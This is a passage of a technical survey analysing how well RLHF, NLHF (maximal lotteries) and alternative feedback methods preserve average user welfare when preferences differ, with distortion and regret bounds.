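NLHF extends this game to policies by requiring both players to stay within the KL limit. When the list of responses is short and there is no KL limit, a linear program can compute the solution. For language models, developers approximate the solution by self-play, training the model against opponents generated from its earlier versions.

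### Why a tie is enough

The proof needs only one comparison, between the NLHF policy π_N and the permitted policy with the highest average utility, π*. Nobody knows which policy π* is, but π_N at least ties with every permitted policy, so it must tie with or beat this one. If x comes from π_N and y from π*, then on average

p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≥ 0.

By the linearization lemma, the left-hand side is at most β(L·AvgUtil(π_N) − ℓ_β·AvgUtil(π*)). That quantity therefore can't be negative, which gives

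AvgUtil(π*) ≤ (L/ℓ_β)·AvgUtil(π_N).

At β = 5, NLHF achieves at least 1/2.53, or about 39%, of the best possible average utility. Running NLHF doesn't require knowing β.

With no KL limit, RLHF has a weaker bound than NLHF because RLHF compares the winner with the best response only through how often each beats sampled opponents, while NLHF compares the two policies directly. The sampling distribution determines how quickly a developer learns each win rate, but with unlimited data it doesn't change the win rates. NLHF's guarantee holds even when the two responses in a pair are not independent, as long as every pair appears sometimes. In the earlier chain of responses with β = 5, RLHF's average utility can fall toward zero, but NLHF's stays at or above about 0.13, however long the chain is.

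The proof also makes almost no use of the KL divergence. It only requires the set of permitted policies to be closed and convex, meaning that the set includes its boundary and every mixture of two policies in it. Gölz and colleagues point out that a limit based on another measure, such as the χ² divergence, would therefore work equally well. The policies that a neural network of fixed size can represent may not form a convex set, because the network may be unable to represent a mixture of two of them.

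### Training with a KL penalty

When training uses a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, each player in the game pays λ times the divergence of their own policy from the reference policy. At the equilibrium π_N, every alternative policy π satisfies

average margin of π_N over π ≥ λ·[D_KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) − D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

If π is no farther from the reference policy than π_N is, the right-hand side is at least zero. The NLHF policy therefore at least ties with every such π, and the same proof gives a factor of L/ℓ_β relative to the best of them. This holds for any λ, but the guarantee is weaker when the penalty is heavy, because π_N then stays very close to the reference policy and is compared only with policies that are at least as close.

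The equilibrium also shows how NLHF differs from RLHF. It satisfies

π_N(x) ∝ π_ref(x)·exp(M(x, π_N)/λ),

where M(x, π_N) is the average margin of x over responses from π_N. RLHF has a fixed reward r(x) in the same place. Under NLHF, the value of producing a response depends on what else the model produces.

### The three-response population

On the earlier three-response population at β = 10, RLHF lost a factor of about 500 because the reference policy almost never produced c and the learned rewards wrongly ranked b above a. NLHF uses the direct comparison between a and b, which a wins 73% of the time, so it moves nearly all the probability to a.

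Solving for the NLHF policy under the same KL limit of log 2 gives these losses:

| Probability of c under the reference policy | Loss factor with RLHF | Loss factor with NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| about 10^−43 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| about 10^−434 | 22 | 1.00 |
| about 10^−1303 | 480 | 1.00 |

In the first row, which is the closest to a realistic reference policy, NLHF does slightly worse than RLHF. Most users value c 0.9 more than a, and a only 0.1 more than b, but the corresponding win margins are almost 1 and 0.46. Win margins therefore exaggerate the benefit of replacing b with a. NLHF uses most of its KL allowance on that change and raises the probability of c to only about 1.2%, whereas RLHF raises it to about 7%.

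NLHF also needs direct comparisons between a and b, which make up only one in 450 million comparisons in this example. Twenty would usually be enough to show which response wins, but collecting them would take about nine billion comparisons in total. The guarantee for "any sampling distribution" assumes unlimited data.

### Limited data and imperfect training

Suppose that every estimated win rate is within ε of its true value. Gölz and colleagues show that the NLHF policy then satisfies

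AvgUtil(π_N) ≥ (ℓ_β/L)·AvgUtil(π*) − 4ε/β.

At β = 5, errors of up to one percentage point reduce average utility by at most 0.008. At β = 1, they can reduce it by 0.04, because choices are noisier and a given utility gap produces a smaller difference in win rates.

If each of n users makes one comparison, ε shrinks roughly like √(log(mn)/n)/μ_min, where μ_min is the probability of sampling the rarest response. With 1,000 equally common responses, a given pair appears in about two of every million comparisons. Measuring that pair's win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 comparisons of the pair, which requires about 1.25 billion comparisons overall for a single prompt.

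Choosing pairs during training reduces the number of comparisons needed. Brodkey and colleagues analyse an algorithm that updates its policy after each comparison. If it compares random pairs, the number of comparisons it needs for a given accuracy grows with the number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2. If it uses the protocol mentioned earlier, in which one response in each pair comes from the current policy, the number grows with m − 1. For 1,000 responses, this protocol needs 500 times fewer comparisons.

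Training also has to find the equilibrium. In the voting example above, c is the best reply to a policy that always produces a, b is the best reply to c, and a is the best reply to b. A model that kept moving toward the best reply could cycle forever, even though the average of its policies over time might approach the maximal lottery. According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), existing algorithms either guarantee convergence only for this average or add an extra penalty that keeps each update close to the previous policy. The paper proposes an algorithm whose final policy converges without the extra penalty if the step size is chosen carefully.

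Using the average requires keeping the earlier policies. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm does this, and produces each response by picking a saved training round at random and following that round's policy. Storing the policies takes little memory when the list of responses is short, but it would take a lot if each policy were a separate large language model.

An approximate equilibrium still guarantees a minimum average utility. Brodkey and colleagues measure a policy's exploitability, the largest average margin by which any permitted policy beats it. An exploitability of ε lowers the guaranteed average utility by at most ε/(2βL), or 2ε/β. For example, if the strongest challenger wins 52.5% of comparisons and loses 47.5%, ε is 0.05, and at β = 5 the guarantee falls by at most 0.02.

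This 0.02 reduction matters little when the best policy has an average utility of 0.5, since the guarantee falls only from 0.197 to 0.177. But in the earlier population with uninformative votes, the best average utility was 0.0247, so an exact equilibrium guarantees only about 0.01, and subtracting 0.02 leaves no guarantee. Small training errors can therefore eliminate the bound on distortion when responses are worth little to most users.

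### When NLHF loses less, and when RLHF does better

NLHF loses much less when most users have the same favourite. Let R be the difference between the average utility of giving every user their own favourite and that of the best permitted policy. Brodkey and colleagues apply the linearization lemma to how far each response falls short of a user's favourite, instead of to the utilities themselves. For an exact equilibrium, this gives

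AvgUtil(π_N) ≥ AvgUtil(π*) − (L/ℓ_β − 1)·R.

In the mild-majority example, giving each person their favourite response would achieve an average utility of 0.541, and the best single response achieves 0.49, so R is 0.051. At β = 5, the new bound guarantees NLHF an average utility of at least 0.412, compared with 0.193 from the general bound. At β = 50, the new bound is negative and gives no information, and NLHF chooses A, the worse response, because A wins a narrow majority. If everyone has the same favourite and the KL limit permits a policy that always produces it, R is zero and NLHF loses no welfare.

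NLHF has a smaller worst-case loss, but RLHF does better on some populations. In the cycle above, suppose that users value their first choice at 1, their second at almost 1 and their third at 0. Response b then has the highest average utility of the three, about 0.75, and RLHF produces only b. The maximal lottery averages about 0.655 because it protects against being beaten by any alternative, which can require giving some probability to less valuable responses. The votes in this example are exact, but the same reasoning applies to noisy choices.

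By contrast, maximal lotteries do better than RLHF in the earlier population where Borda failed, and where RLHF chose c and lost a factor of about 3.2. Response a ties with b and beats c, so a maximal lottery never produces c, however often the developer samples each response. The tie allows more than one maximal lottery, and some mix a with b. The bound of L/ℓ_β holds for all of them, and in this population the loss is at most a factor of about 1.4.

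### Randomness and near-duplicates

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the equilibrium has to be random when no response has majority support against all others. Users may then get different answers to the same prompt. If a developer made the model always give its most likely response, the guarantee would no longer apply. In the cycle above, the most likely response is a, which loses to c by 60% of the votes to 40%.

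Randomness also improves the worst case. Alipour and Goyal consider rules that always choose a single response and are given the win rates only to a fixed precision, including rules that are given only the winner of each pair. They prove that for large β, any such rule has distortion at least about 5β/8. The maximal lottery's distortion is close to β/2.

Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicate responses can still change a maximal lottery, however similar they are, whereas exact copies affect only how it divides probability among them. Suppose the developer adds a paraphrase of a to the cycle, with the same win rates against b and c as the original. If users choose the paraphrase over the original 50.1% of the time, the paraphrase takes all of a's 50% probability.

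This change hardly affects users, because they value the two texts almost equally. A near-copy can matter more if substantially different responses were tied, because a tiny advantage may then decide which one the lottery produces. A KL penalty makes the outcome less sensitive. At λ = 0.1, a 50.1% preference for one of two near-copies with otherwise equal records changes their relative odds by at most 2%.

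### Bounds for other rules

Alipour and Goyal provide most of the known bounds for other voting rules under noisy choices. The table combines them with the bounds from Gölz and colleagues for the case with no KL limit.

| Rule | Distortion can be at least | Distortion is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries (NLHF) | L/ℓ_β | L/ℓ_β |
| Borda (RLHF) | close to β, for large β | 2L/ℓ_β |
| Copeland | close to β, for large β | 2L/ℓ_β |
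| Plurality Veto and Pruned Plurality Veto | (β ln m)/6 | no bound given |
| Plurality | about half the smaller of e^β and m | e^(2β)/β |
| Random voter's favourite | close to m | m·e^β |

Maximal lotteries, Borda and Copeland use comparisons between all pairs, and the upper bounds on their welfare loss don't grow with the number of responses. The other rules rely on which responses are ranked first or last, and noise makes those positions unreliable. At β = 10 with 1,000 responses, maximal lotteries lose at most a factor of 5, and Borda and Copeland lose at most a factor of 10. Plurality Veto can lose a factor of more than 11, and plurality can lose a factor of about 500.

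Alipour and Goyal find it surprising that Copeland and Borda have the same upper bound on distortion, because Copeland does much better than Borda when costs are distances. Maximal lotteries do well in both settings, and their metric distortion is only 3.

The bounds for these other voting rules don't show how training methods based on them would perform under a KL limit. Such a limit can greatly increase the loss, as it does for RLHF. Gölz and colleagues leave the distortion of alignment methods other than RLHF, DPO and NLHF as an open question.

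## Does richer feedback reduce the loss?

The factor L/ℓ_β is unavoidable when each user makes one comparison and the developer knows nothing else about them. A developer can avoid it by collecting more informative answers or by assuming that users disagree only in certain ways.

### Two answers from each user

Suppose x and y each win half of their comparisons with each other. Every user may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer x and the other half y. One answer per user can't distinguish these populations, but asking each user to judge the pair twice can, if the noise in the two answers is independent. Indifferent users repeat their first choice 50% of the time, while at β = 5, users whose utilities for x and y differ by 1 repeat it 98.7% of the time.

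Here x and y have equal average utility in both populations, so the difference matters only to a developer who cares how utility is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, the product of users' utilities, is higher for the response worth 2 to everyone. The choice also affects average utility when one side of an even split cares much more than the other, as in the earlier population whose votes were uninformative.

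*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether observed disagreement comes from lasting differences between users, from forced choices that hide some answers, or from both. Letting users declare a tie would distinguish the two populations above with only one answer per user, provided that indifferent users chose that option.

To recover the whole distribution of preferences from so few answers, theorists assume more structure. In a linear model, each response has d numerical features, each user has a weight for every feature, and utility is the weighted sum of the features. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis proved, according to Halpern and colleagues, that under Bradley–Terry choices one comparison per user can't identify the distribution of weights, but two can under mild conditions. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, proved the same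 for users who never make mistakes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how developers could use such data to infer hidden types of users and train a policy for each type.

Asking for the best of three responses also helps. Suppose that x and x′ are near-copies, that half the users strongly prefer both to a third response, y, and that the other half strongly prefer y. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if all users were indifferent. But when users choose the best of the three, y gets about half the choices, compared with a third if they were indifferent. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that pairwise comparisons can't identify correlations like the one between the utilities of x and x′, but that best-of-three choices can, again under structural assumptions. The rankings from InstructGPT's labelers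 contained this information, but splitting them into pairs and pooling the pairs discards it.

These results are consistent with the earlier lower bound for several comparisons per user, which applies to RLHF, NLHF and other rules that rarely or never choose a Condorcet loser, a response that loses every majority contest. To do better, a developer must keep each user's answers together and sometimes choose a Condorcet loser. The evidence for choosing one can be weak. In the population whose votes gave no information, the best response wins both of a user's comparisons only slightly more often than the others do, and it takes about 5,000 users per response to reduce the standard error to the size of that difference.

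### When one comparison is enough

Ge and colleagues also prove that one comparison per user is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. They avoid the lower bound by assuming that every user's weight vector has length 1 and that the developer can find two responses that differ in any chosen combination of features.

Suppose 49% of users care only about tone and want it informal, while 51% care mainly about detail and slightly prefer a formal tone. Their weights on formality and detail are (−1, 0) and (0.1, 0.995). When two responses differ only in tone, the formal one wins 51 to 49. If the formal response is also less detailed, by a little more than a tenth of the difference in tone, the 51% switch and the formal response loses every vote, which shows how little they care about tone compared with detail. The average weight on formality is 0.51 × 0.1 − 0.49 = −0.439,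 so the informal tone is better for users on average.

To estimate the average weights, the developer asks each user about a random direction q, a vector of length 1 that says how the two responses differ. Let Q(q) be the share of users who prefer the response that lies further in that direction. Then

average θ = (1/c_d) · E[Q(q)·q],

where the constant c_d depends only on the number of features. The formula works because the directions that one user prefers fill half a sphere centred on θ, so their average points along θ. All users have weights of the same total length, so each contributes equally.

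The assumption about length serves the same purpose as the unit-sum normalization in the classical theory. It implies that anyone who cares little about tone cares a lot about something else. If the 51% had weights a tenth as large, they would still give the same answers, so the formula would give them ten times too much influence. The requirement on pairs is also demanding, since a language model may be unable to produce every combination of features. Ge and colleagues describe their positive results as a theoretical ceiling.

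### Asking how much people care

If people could rate responses reliably on the scale from 0 to 1, one rating per user would be enough to reduce distortion to 1, because the average rating of each response would converge to its average utility. In the population whose votes were uninformative, about 110 ratings of the best response would reduce the standard error to the size of that response's advantage.

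Users could answer yes or no instead of giving a number. Suppose the developer draws a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 for each user and asks whether a response is worth at least t. A user with utility u says yes with probability u, so the share of yes answers estimates average utility. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) describes a related scheme by Bhaskar and colleagues, whose distortion approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

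The weakness of these methods is that they require people to use the scale in the same way. In the same population, the mild majority values every response except the best one at 0.01. If its members rated those responses 0.03 instead, the ratings would rank the best response last.

Amanatidis and colleagues study how much a few numerical questions reduce the loss when every voter has already ranked all m responses without error. Their rules are deterministic, and only the top row of bounds below requires normalized utilities.

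| Questions per voter | Distortion |
|---|---|
| None | order m² with unit-sum utilities |
| λ, about the voter's top λ responses | at most 1 + (m − 1)/λ |
| Order log m | order √m |
| Order k·log m | order m^(1/(k+1)) |
| Order (log m)² | constant |

The rule in the second row adds up the utilities that voters report and elects the response with the highest total, W. The best response, x, has a reported total of at most W. A voter who was not asked about x values it no more than any of their top λ responses, and so no more than the average of those λ. These averages add up to at most (m − 1)W/λ over all such voters, because none of the m − 1 other responses has a reported total above W. The total utility of x is therefore at most 1 + (m − 1)/λ times the winner's. With 100 responses and ten questions per voter, this bound is 10.9, whereas the worst-case ratio for a deterministic rule that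 uses only rankings is at least 4,901.

The other rules use binary search to find, for each voter, the last response in the ranking that is worth at least a given fraction of the voter's favourite. Each search takes about log₂ m questions. Repeating it for k different fractions divides the ranking into bands. Utilities within a band differ by at most a factor of m^(1/(k+1)), and the rules treat them all as equal to the lowest. Responses below the last band are worth so little that ignoring them adds about the same factor to the loss.

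Amanatidis and colleagues prove that with λ ≥ 2 questions per voter, distortion is at least of order m^(1/(2(λ+1))), so no fixed number of questions can keep it constant as m grows. Voters don't have to answer precisely, because errors of up to a constant factor only worsen the constants in the upper bounds. A rule can also ask whether one response is at least d times as good as another. With order (log m)² such questions, it achieves constant distortion for unit-sum utilities. But for the earlier case of 10^60 possible 20-word responses, (log₂ m)² is about 40,000, and each user would first have to rank all the responses, so these methods are practical only for short lists.

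It is easier to ask users whether a preference is strong or weak, and Ge and colleagues note that many preference datasets already include such answers. In their model, one such answer per user is enough to identify the entire distribution of preferences. This holds for almost any threshold between strong and weak, as long as the threshold means the same thing to every user.

A developer could also predict utilities instead of asking about them. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues distinguish such predictions from the reliable answers that earlier work assumed. To limit the loss from a bad prediction, the developer can follow the prediction with probability 1 − q and use the stable lottery rule otherwise. The loss is then at most a factor of 1/(1 − q) if the prediction identifies the best response, and at most 2√m/q under unit-sum utilities if it is useless. With m = 100 responses, these bounds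 are 1.11 and 200 at q = 0.1, and 2 and 40 at q = 0.5.

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use response times to recover the average utility of anonymous users who each make one choice.

They rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options. The running total drifts at a rate v, equal to the difference in utility, and the person chooses when the total reaches b or −b. Without the response times, this is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b. At β = 5, someone with a utility gap of 0.1 takes about 2.5 times as long on average as someone with a gap of 1. In the mild-majority example, supporters of A would therefore take much longer to choose than supporters of B.

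The estimate of the average utility gap is

(1/n) · Σ zᵢ·w(tᵢ),

where zᵢ is 1 if user i picks x and −1 if they pick y, tᵢ is the time they take, and w is a weight that depends on b. A very fast choice gets a weight of about b/t, and a slow one gets almost none. Echenique and colleagues prove that the expected value of this estimate equals the true average gap for any distribution of preferences. If b is unknown, they estimate it from the same response times, mainly the shortest ones.

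The proof requires all users to share the same b, because otherwise a hasty user, who decides on little evidence, would look like someone with strong preferences. Bradley–Terry models with a common β make the same assumption. Response times also include reading time, which may be longer than decision time when the responses are long. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems.

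They tested the method on simulated data and on an existing dataset of people's choices between rewards available at different times. It performed as well as a version that was given b, while a method that used only the choices stopped improving while still biased. These tests don't show whether the method works for judgments of language-model responses, and standard preference datasets don't yet record response times.

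### The sign estimator

Another option is to keep collecting anonymous single comparisons but change how the reward model learns from them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, replace the logistic penalty with a count of the comparisons that the reward model gets wrong. Their estimator minimizes

−E[(2Y − 1) · sign(r(x) − r(y))],

where Y is 1 if the user picks x and 0 if they pick y. Unlike the logistic penalty, this loss ignores the size of the reward difference.

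The method recovers the order of average utilities if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for every group of users whose utilities differ from the average, an equally large group differs by the same amounts in the opposite direction. As written, the assumption covers one response at a time, but the proof works only if it holds for the difference between two responses. If x and y have equal average utility, the deviations from the average then cancel and each wins half the time. Raising the average utility of x can only raise its win rate, so x wins a majority against y exactly when its average utility is higher.

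Under this condition, the best response beats every other one. Copeland's rule and maximal lotteries would therefore select it too, and without a KL limit their distortion would be 1. The sign estimator's advantage is that it fits an ordinary reward model, so it can pool data from many pairs that users have compared only once.

RLHF's usual reward model can be wrong even when disagreement is symmetric. Aouad and colleagues analyse a linear model in which the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution. They show that RLHF then learns a weighted average of users' preferences, with less weight on users who choose more predictably. In one of their examples, half the users have weights (2, −1) on two features and half have (0, 1), so the average is (1, 0). RLHF gives each user in the first group, whose preferences are stronger, about 68% as much influence as a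 user in the second, and the direction it learns is 13 degrees away from the average.

If all users' weight vectors had the same length, as Ge and colleagues assume, and the feature differences were spread equally in every direction, each user would count equally. RLHF would then learn the right direction without any change to its loss function.

The sign estimator doesn't help in the case that most clearly motivates it. Aouad and colleagues consider users who choose between a new option and an outside option worth 0. If 70% value the new option at 1 and 30% value it at −10, the new option's average utility is −2.3, but it wins 51.2% of comparisons. RLHF prefers it, and so does the sign estimator, because this population isn't symmetric. Single comparisons can't show whether a population is symmetric, because the earlier population whose votes looked like coin flips is asymmetric but produces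 the same data as a population of indifferent users, which is symmetric.

Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 200 simulated users, chosen from more than 2,500 "digital twins" that were each built from a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated user was to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then fitted a linear utility with 2,880 features to each simulated user and treated these utilities as the truth. They did not impose symmetry.

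The table shows the angle between the learned and true average preferences, and the share of pairs on which the two disagree. For the lower row, the researchers exaggerated how much the personas differ from the average.

| Differences between personas | RLHF: angle | Sign estimator: angle | RLHF: disagreement | Sign estimator: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
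| Scaled up by 12 | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The improvement is consistent, but the results don't measure how much average utility users would gain, since a disagreement may concern two responses of nearly equal value. The true utilities are also linear by construction and come from a language model's guesses about people. The paper describes 4,000 sampled users with five comparisons each, or 20,000 in all, yet gives its headline results for 200,000 comparisons.

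Training is also harder, because finding the exact minimum of this loss is NP-hard in general. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace the sign function with a smooth curve that they sharpen during training. In theory, the error in the angle shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the amount of data, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

### Knowing who gave which answer

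The same experiments included a method that uses annotators' identities to group them by their answers, then fits a reward model to each group. It did better than RLHF with two groups but worse with three or five, and the sign estimator did better than all three versions. Five answers per annotator may be too few to group them reliably.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average reward cannot in general be learned from anonymous preferences, because populations with different average rewards can make the same choices. The sign estimator avoids this result only by assuming symmetry.

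A developer who knows which annotator made each judgment can in principle recover the average utility gap between two options. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, one that values A 0.1 more than B and one that values B 1 more than A. One labeler from each group judges the pair, and β is 5. Both pick A with probability 0.42%, and both pick B with probability 37.5%. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is −4.5, which is β times the sum of the two utility gaps, 0.1 − 1. A developer who kept only the unanimous judgments could therefore divide by 2β to get the correct average gap of −0.45.

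But this method discards 62% of the judged pairs, and that share grows with the number of groups. If ten labelers were all indifferent, they would all agree only 0.2% of the time. Echenique and colleagues report that Shirali and colleagues prove a more general conflict between consistency, meaning that the estimate converges to the right answer, and using data efficiently.

### What the options cost

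| Option | Extra cost | Assumption that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two comparisons or a best-of-three choice | More work per user, and records that keep each user's answers together | Preferences follow the assumed structure |
| Ratings or strong/weak labels | A harder question | Everyone uses the scale in the same way |
| Response times | Recording the time of each answer | Everyone needs the same amount of evidence to decide |
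| Known annotators or groups | Loss of anonymity, and many answers from each user or group | Each user or group has stable preferences |
| Sign estimator | Harder training, but no new data | Disagreement is symmetric |

Response times and the sign estimator are the easiest to try because users don't have to do anything new, but their assumptions are hard to check from the data they use. Ratings take more effort, but a developer could collect them for a small sample of prompts and see whether the responses that win majorities also have the highest average ratings. If they often don't, disagreement is probably not symmetric, or people use the rating scale differently. Asking the same users for two comparisons could help distinguish these explanations, although that may take thousands of users per response.

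## Do the bounds describe real training?

The bounds assume that users' comparisons follow Bradley–Terry models with the same β, that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that training can give every response its own score. How relevant the bounds are to an actual model depends on how closely these assumptions hold and whether real populations resemble the worst-case ones.

### How large is β?

Choices depend only on β multiplied by the utility gap, so an error rate can be used to estimate that product but not β alone. The InstructGPT labelers agreed about 73% of the time. Labelers with identical tastes would agree that often if each picked the better response 84% of the time. The log-odds of 84% is 1.66, so β would be 1.66 divided by the typical utility gap between two responses. The table shows the effect of varying that gap.

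| Typical utility gap | Implied β | Unavoidable factor | Upper bound for RLHF with no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.6 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. If that means users pick the worse response at least 20% of the time, the log-odds of picking the better response are at most 1.39, and the values of β are somewhat lower.

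The estimates of β are higher if part of the disagreement comes from differences in taste. Suppose 90% of labelers prefer the same response in each pair. For two labelers to agree 73% of the time, each must choose the response they prefer 92.5% of the time, which raises β from 5.5 to 8.4 at a utility gap of 0.3. Agreement between labelers therefore gives a minimum for β but no maximum. Since no utility gap exceeds 1, β must be at least 1.66, and the unavoidable factor at least 1.2.

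Gölz and colleagues get their figure of 4.60 for β by assuming that users pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. But people also make mistakes through inattention. If users clicked at random 2% of the time, they would err on 1% of the clearest pairs even at β = 50. Random clicks move every win rate toward 50% by the same proportion, so they don't change the unavoidable factor. A 1% error rate on the clearest pairs is therefore compatible with a factor of 2.3 and with a factor of 25. To tell which is right, researchers would need to know how often people choose the better response when two responses are close in quality, and how close those responses are.

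Some evidence suggests that people choose more reliably when more is at stake, as the theory requires. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use memory, ten participants repeated their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Their "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. Ten people are too few to estimate β well, but repeated judgments by one person separate noise from differences in taste if the person doesn't remember the first answer.

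β probably also varies between people. If it ranges from 2 to 10, the proof of the linearization lemma still works, with the steepest tangent and the shallowest chord. The factor becomes (10/4)/(σ(2) − 1/2), or about 6.6. That is worse than the factor of 5.0 when everyone has β = 10, because the devoted minority may be careless and the mild majority careful.

A more basic objection is that some answers may not express preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to decades of research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, form preferences on the spot from contextual cues, and interpret the same question differently. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's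 judgment of whether content was harmful.

No value of β describes errors that lean in one direction. Such biases do limited harm if they are small, because the NLHF guarantee tolerates errors in the win rates. At β = 5, biases of up to five percentage points lower the guaranteed average utility by at most 0.04. Unlike sampling errors, these biases don't shrink as the developer collects more data.

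### What majority labels remove

The bounds rely on how often each response wins. Developers who train on majority labels discard these frequencies, which turns RLHF's implicit rule from Borda into Copeland. Larger panels of labelers lose more of this information. If 60% of users would choose x over y, a panel of three labels x the winner 65% of the time, which still reflects a modest preference, but a panel of 101 does so 98% of the time.

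With no KL limit, majority labels hardly affect RLHF's worst case at high β. With a KL penalty, the sizes of the rewards matter too, and majority labels distort them. If x wins 51% of individual choices, the best-fitting rewards differ by 0.04, and training with a penalty weight of 0.1 multiplies the odds of x by about 1.5. If majority labelling makes every label favour x, no finite difference fits best, because a larger one always reduces the training loss. The size of the difference then depends on when training stops or on clipping, not on how people chose.

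Majority labels also undermine the guarantee for NLHF. Its proof requires the policy to tie with the best permitted one in average win rate, but with majority labels it ties in majorities won instead. In the earlier cycle of three responses, the lottery would change from 50%, 20% and 30% to a third each.

Some methods go further and treat disagreement as error. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes estimating each annotator's reliability along with a single hidden correct label, and giving priority to the most reliable sources. This makes sense if a correct label exists. But if tastes differ, an annotator from a minority with strong preferences may look unreliable for disagreeing with the majority, and so lose influence.

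### What counts as zero

A ratio of utilities depends on where the scale starts. If the best policy has an average utility of 0.5 and a method achieves 0.1, the method loses a factor of 5. Replacing every utility u with (1 + u)/2 halves all utility gaps, and doubling β offsets this, so every user chooses with the same probabilities as before. But the averages become 0.75 and 0.55, and the loss falls to a factor of about 1.36.

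The general bound moves the opposite way. If β was 10, doubling it raises the unavoidable factor from 5 to 10, even though the users and the model are the same. The theorems allow for utilities near zero, but the rescaled population has none.

Knowing that responses are worth something to everyone would therefore improve the guarantee. If every response is worth at least c to every user, one can rescale the part of the range above c to run from 0 to 1 and apply the NLHF bound there. The loss is then at most

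1/(c + (1 − c)/K), where K is the value of L/ℓ_β at β(1 − c).

At β = 10 and c = 0.5, this gives 1.43 instead of 5. Such a floor is plausible when all the candidate responses are competent, but pairwise comparisons can't confirm it because they show only differences between responses.

Letting zero stand for getting no response is a natural choice, but some responses are worse than none, and the ratio isn't meaningful when an average is negative. In the earlier example from Aouad and colleagues, RLHF selects a new option with an average utility of −2.3 over an outside option worth 0. Rescaling utilities from [−10, 1] to [0, 1] gives the outside option 0.91 and the new option 0.70. The loss is then a factor of only 1.3, even though the new option leaves people worse off on average than choosing nothing.

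### Measuring the loss as a difference

Regret is the average utility of the best permitted policy minus that of the trained one. Because it is a difference rather than a ratio, adding a constant to every utility leaves it unchanged, which avoids the zero-point problem. Changing the unit of utility does change regret, but β changes in the opposite proportion, so β times regret stays the same. In the rescaling example, regret falls from 0.4 to 0.2 as β doubles.

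The NLHF proof also bounds regret. An NLHF policy at least ties with the best permitted policy, so its regret is at most the largest average utility gap compatible with a tie. In the worst case, a minority of users each lose 1 and the majority each gain a little. At β = 5, about 42% of users lose 1 and 58% gain 0.35, for a regret of 0.21. With many responses, no rule can guarantee lower regret from one comparison per user, because there is a population in which every pair of responses ties.

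| β | Unavoidable ratio | Unavoidable regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 0.45 |

The ratio grows without bound as β increases, but regret never exceeds 0.5. NLHF is the best method by either measure, so the argument for it doesn't depend on using ratios.

The exponential loss of RLHF under a KL limit looks much less serious when measured as regret. In the three-response example at β = 10, the ratio is about 500, but the regret is only 0.1, because the better of the two available responses is worth 1/β to most users. At β = 20, the ratio rises to millions while the regret falls to 0.05.

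Regret averages individual gains and losses, so a small value can hide a large loss for a few people. In the population whose votes revealed nothing, regret is about 0.015 at β = 5, but the devoted minority, 2.47% of users, lose almost all the welfare they could have had. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines what generates RLHF's shortfall, participant by participant.

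### Adding up utilities across people

Both measures add one person's utility to another's. In the mild-majority example, A is the worse response only because its supporters' gain of 0.1 is smaller than the other group's gain of 1 on a shared scale. Someone who rejects comparisons of utility between people has no reason to call electing A a mistake.

Aouad and colleagues defend adding utilities by arguing that it follows from widely accepted axioms. They acknowledge that the underlying theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, while their utilities describe definite outcomes. The best-known result of this kind, which John Harsanyi proved in 1955, shows that under certain axioms social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. It also leaves a gap, because preferences alone don't determine the weights.

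The distortion results set the weights by assuming that everyone has the same β. Two people who choose equally reliably between x and y are then treated as caring equally about the difference. This makes it possible to compare utilities between people, but it treats careful choosers as if they had strong preferences. Low distortion also doesn't guarantee a good result on objectives other than the sum of utilities, such as Nash welfare.

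### When the reward model cannot score responses freely

The upper bounds for RLHF require the Borda winner to receive the highest reward, which is guaranteed only if training can adjust each response's reward separately. Real reward models instead use shared parameters so that they can score responses and prompts that nobody has compared.

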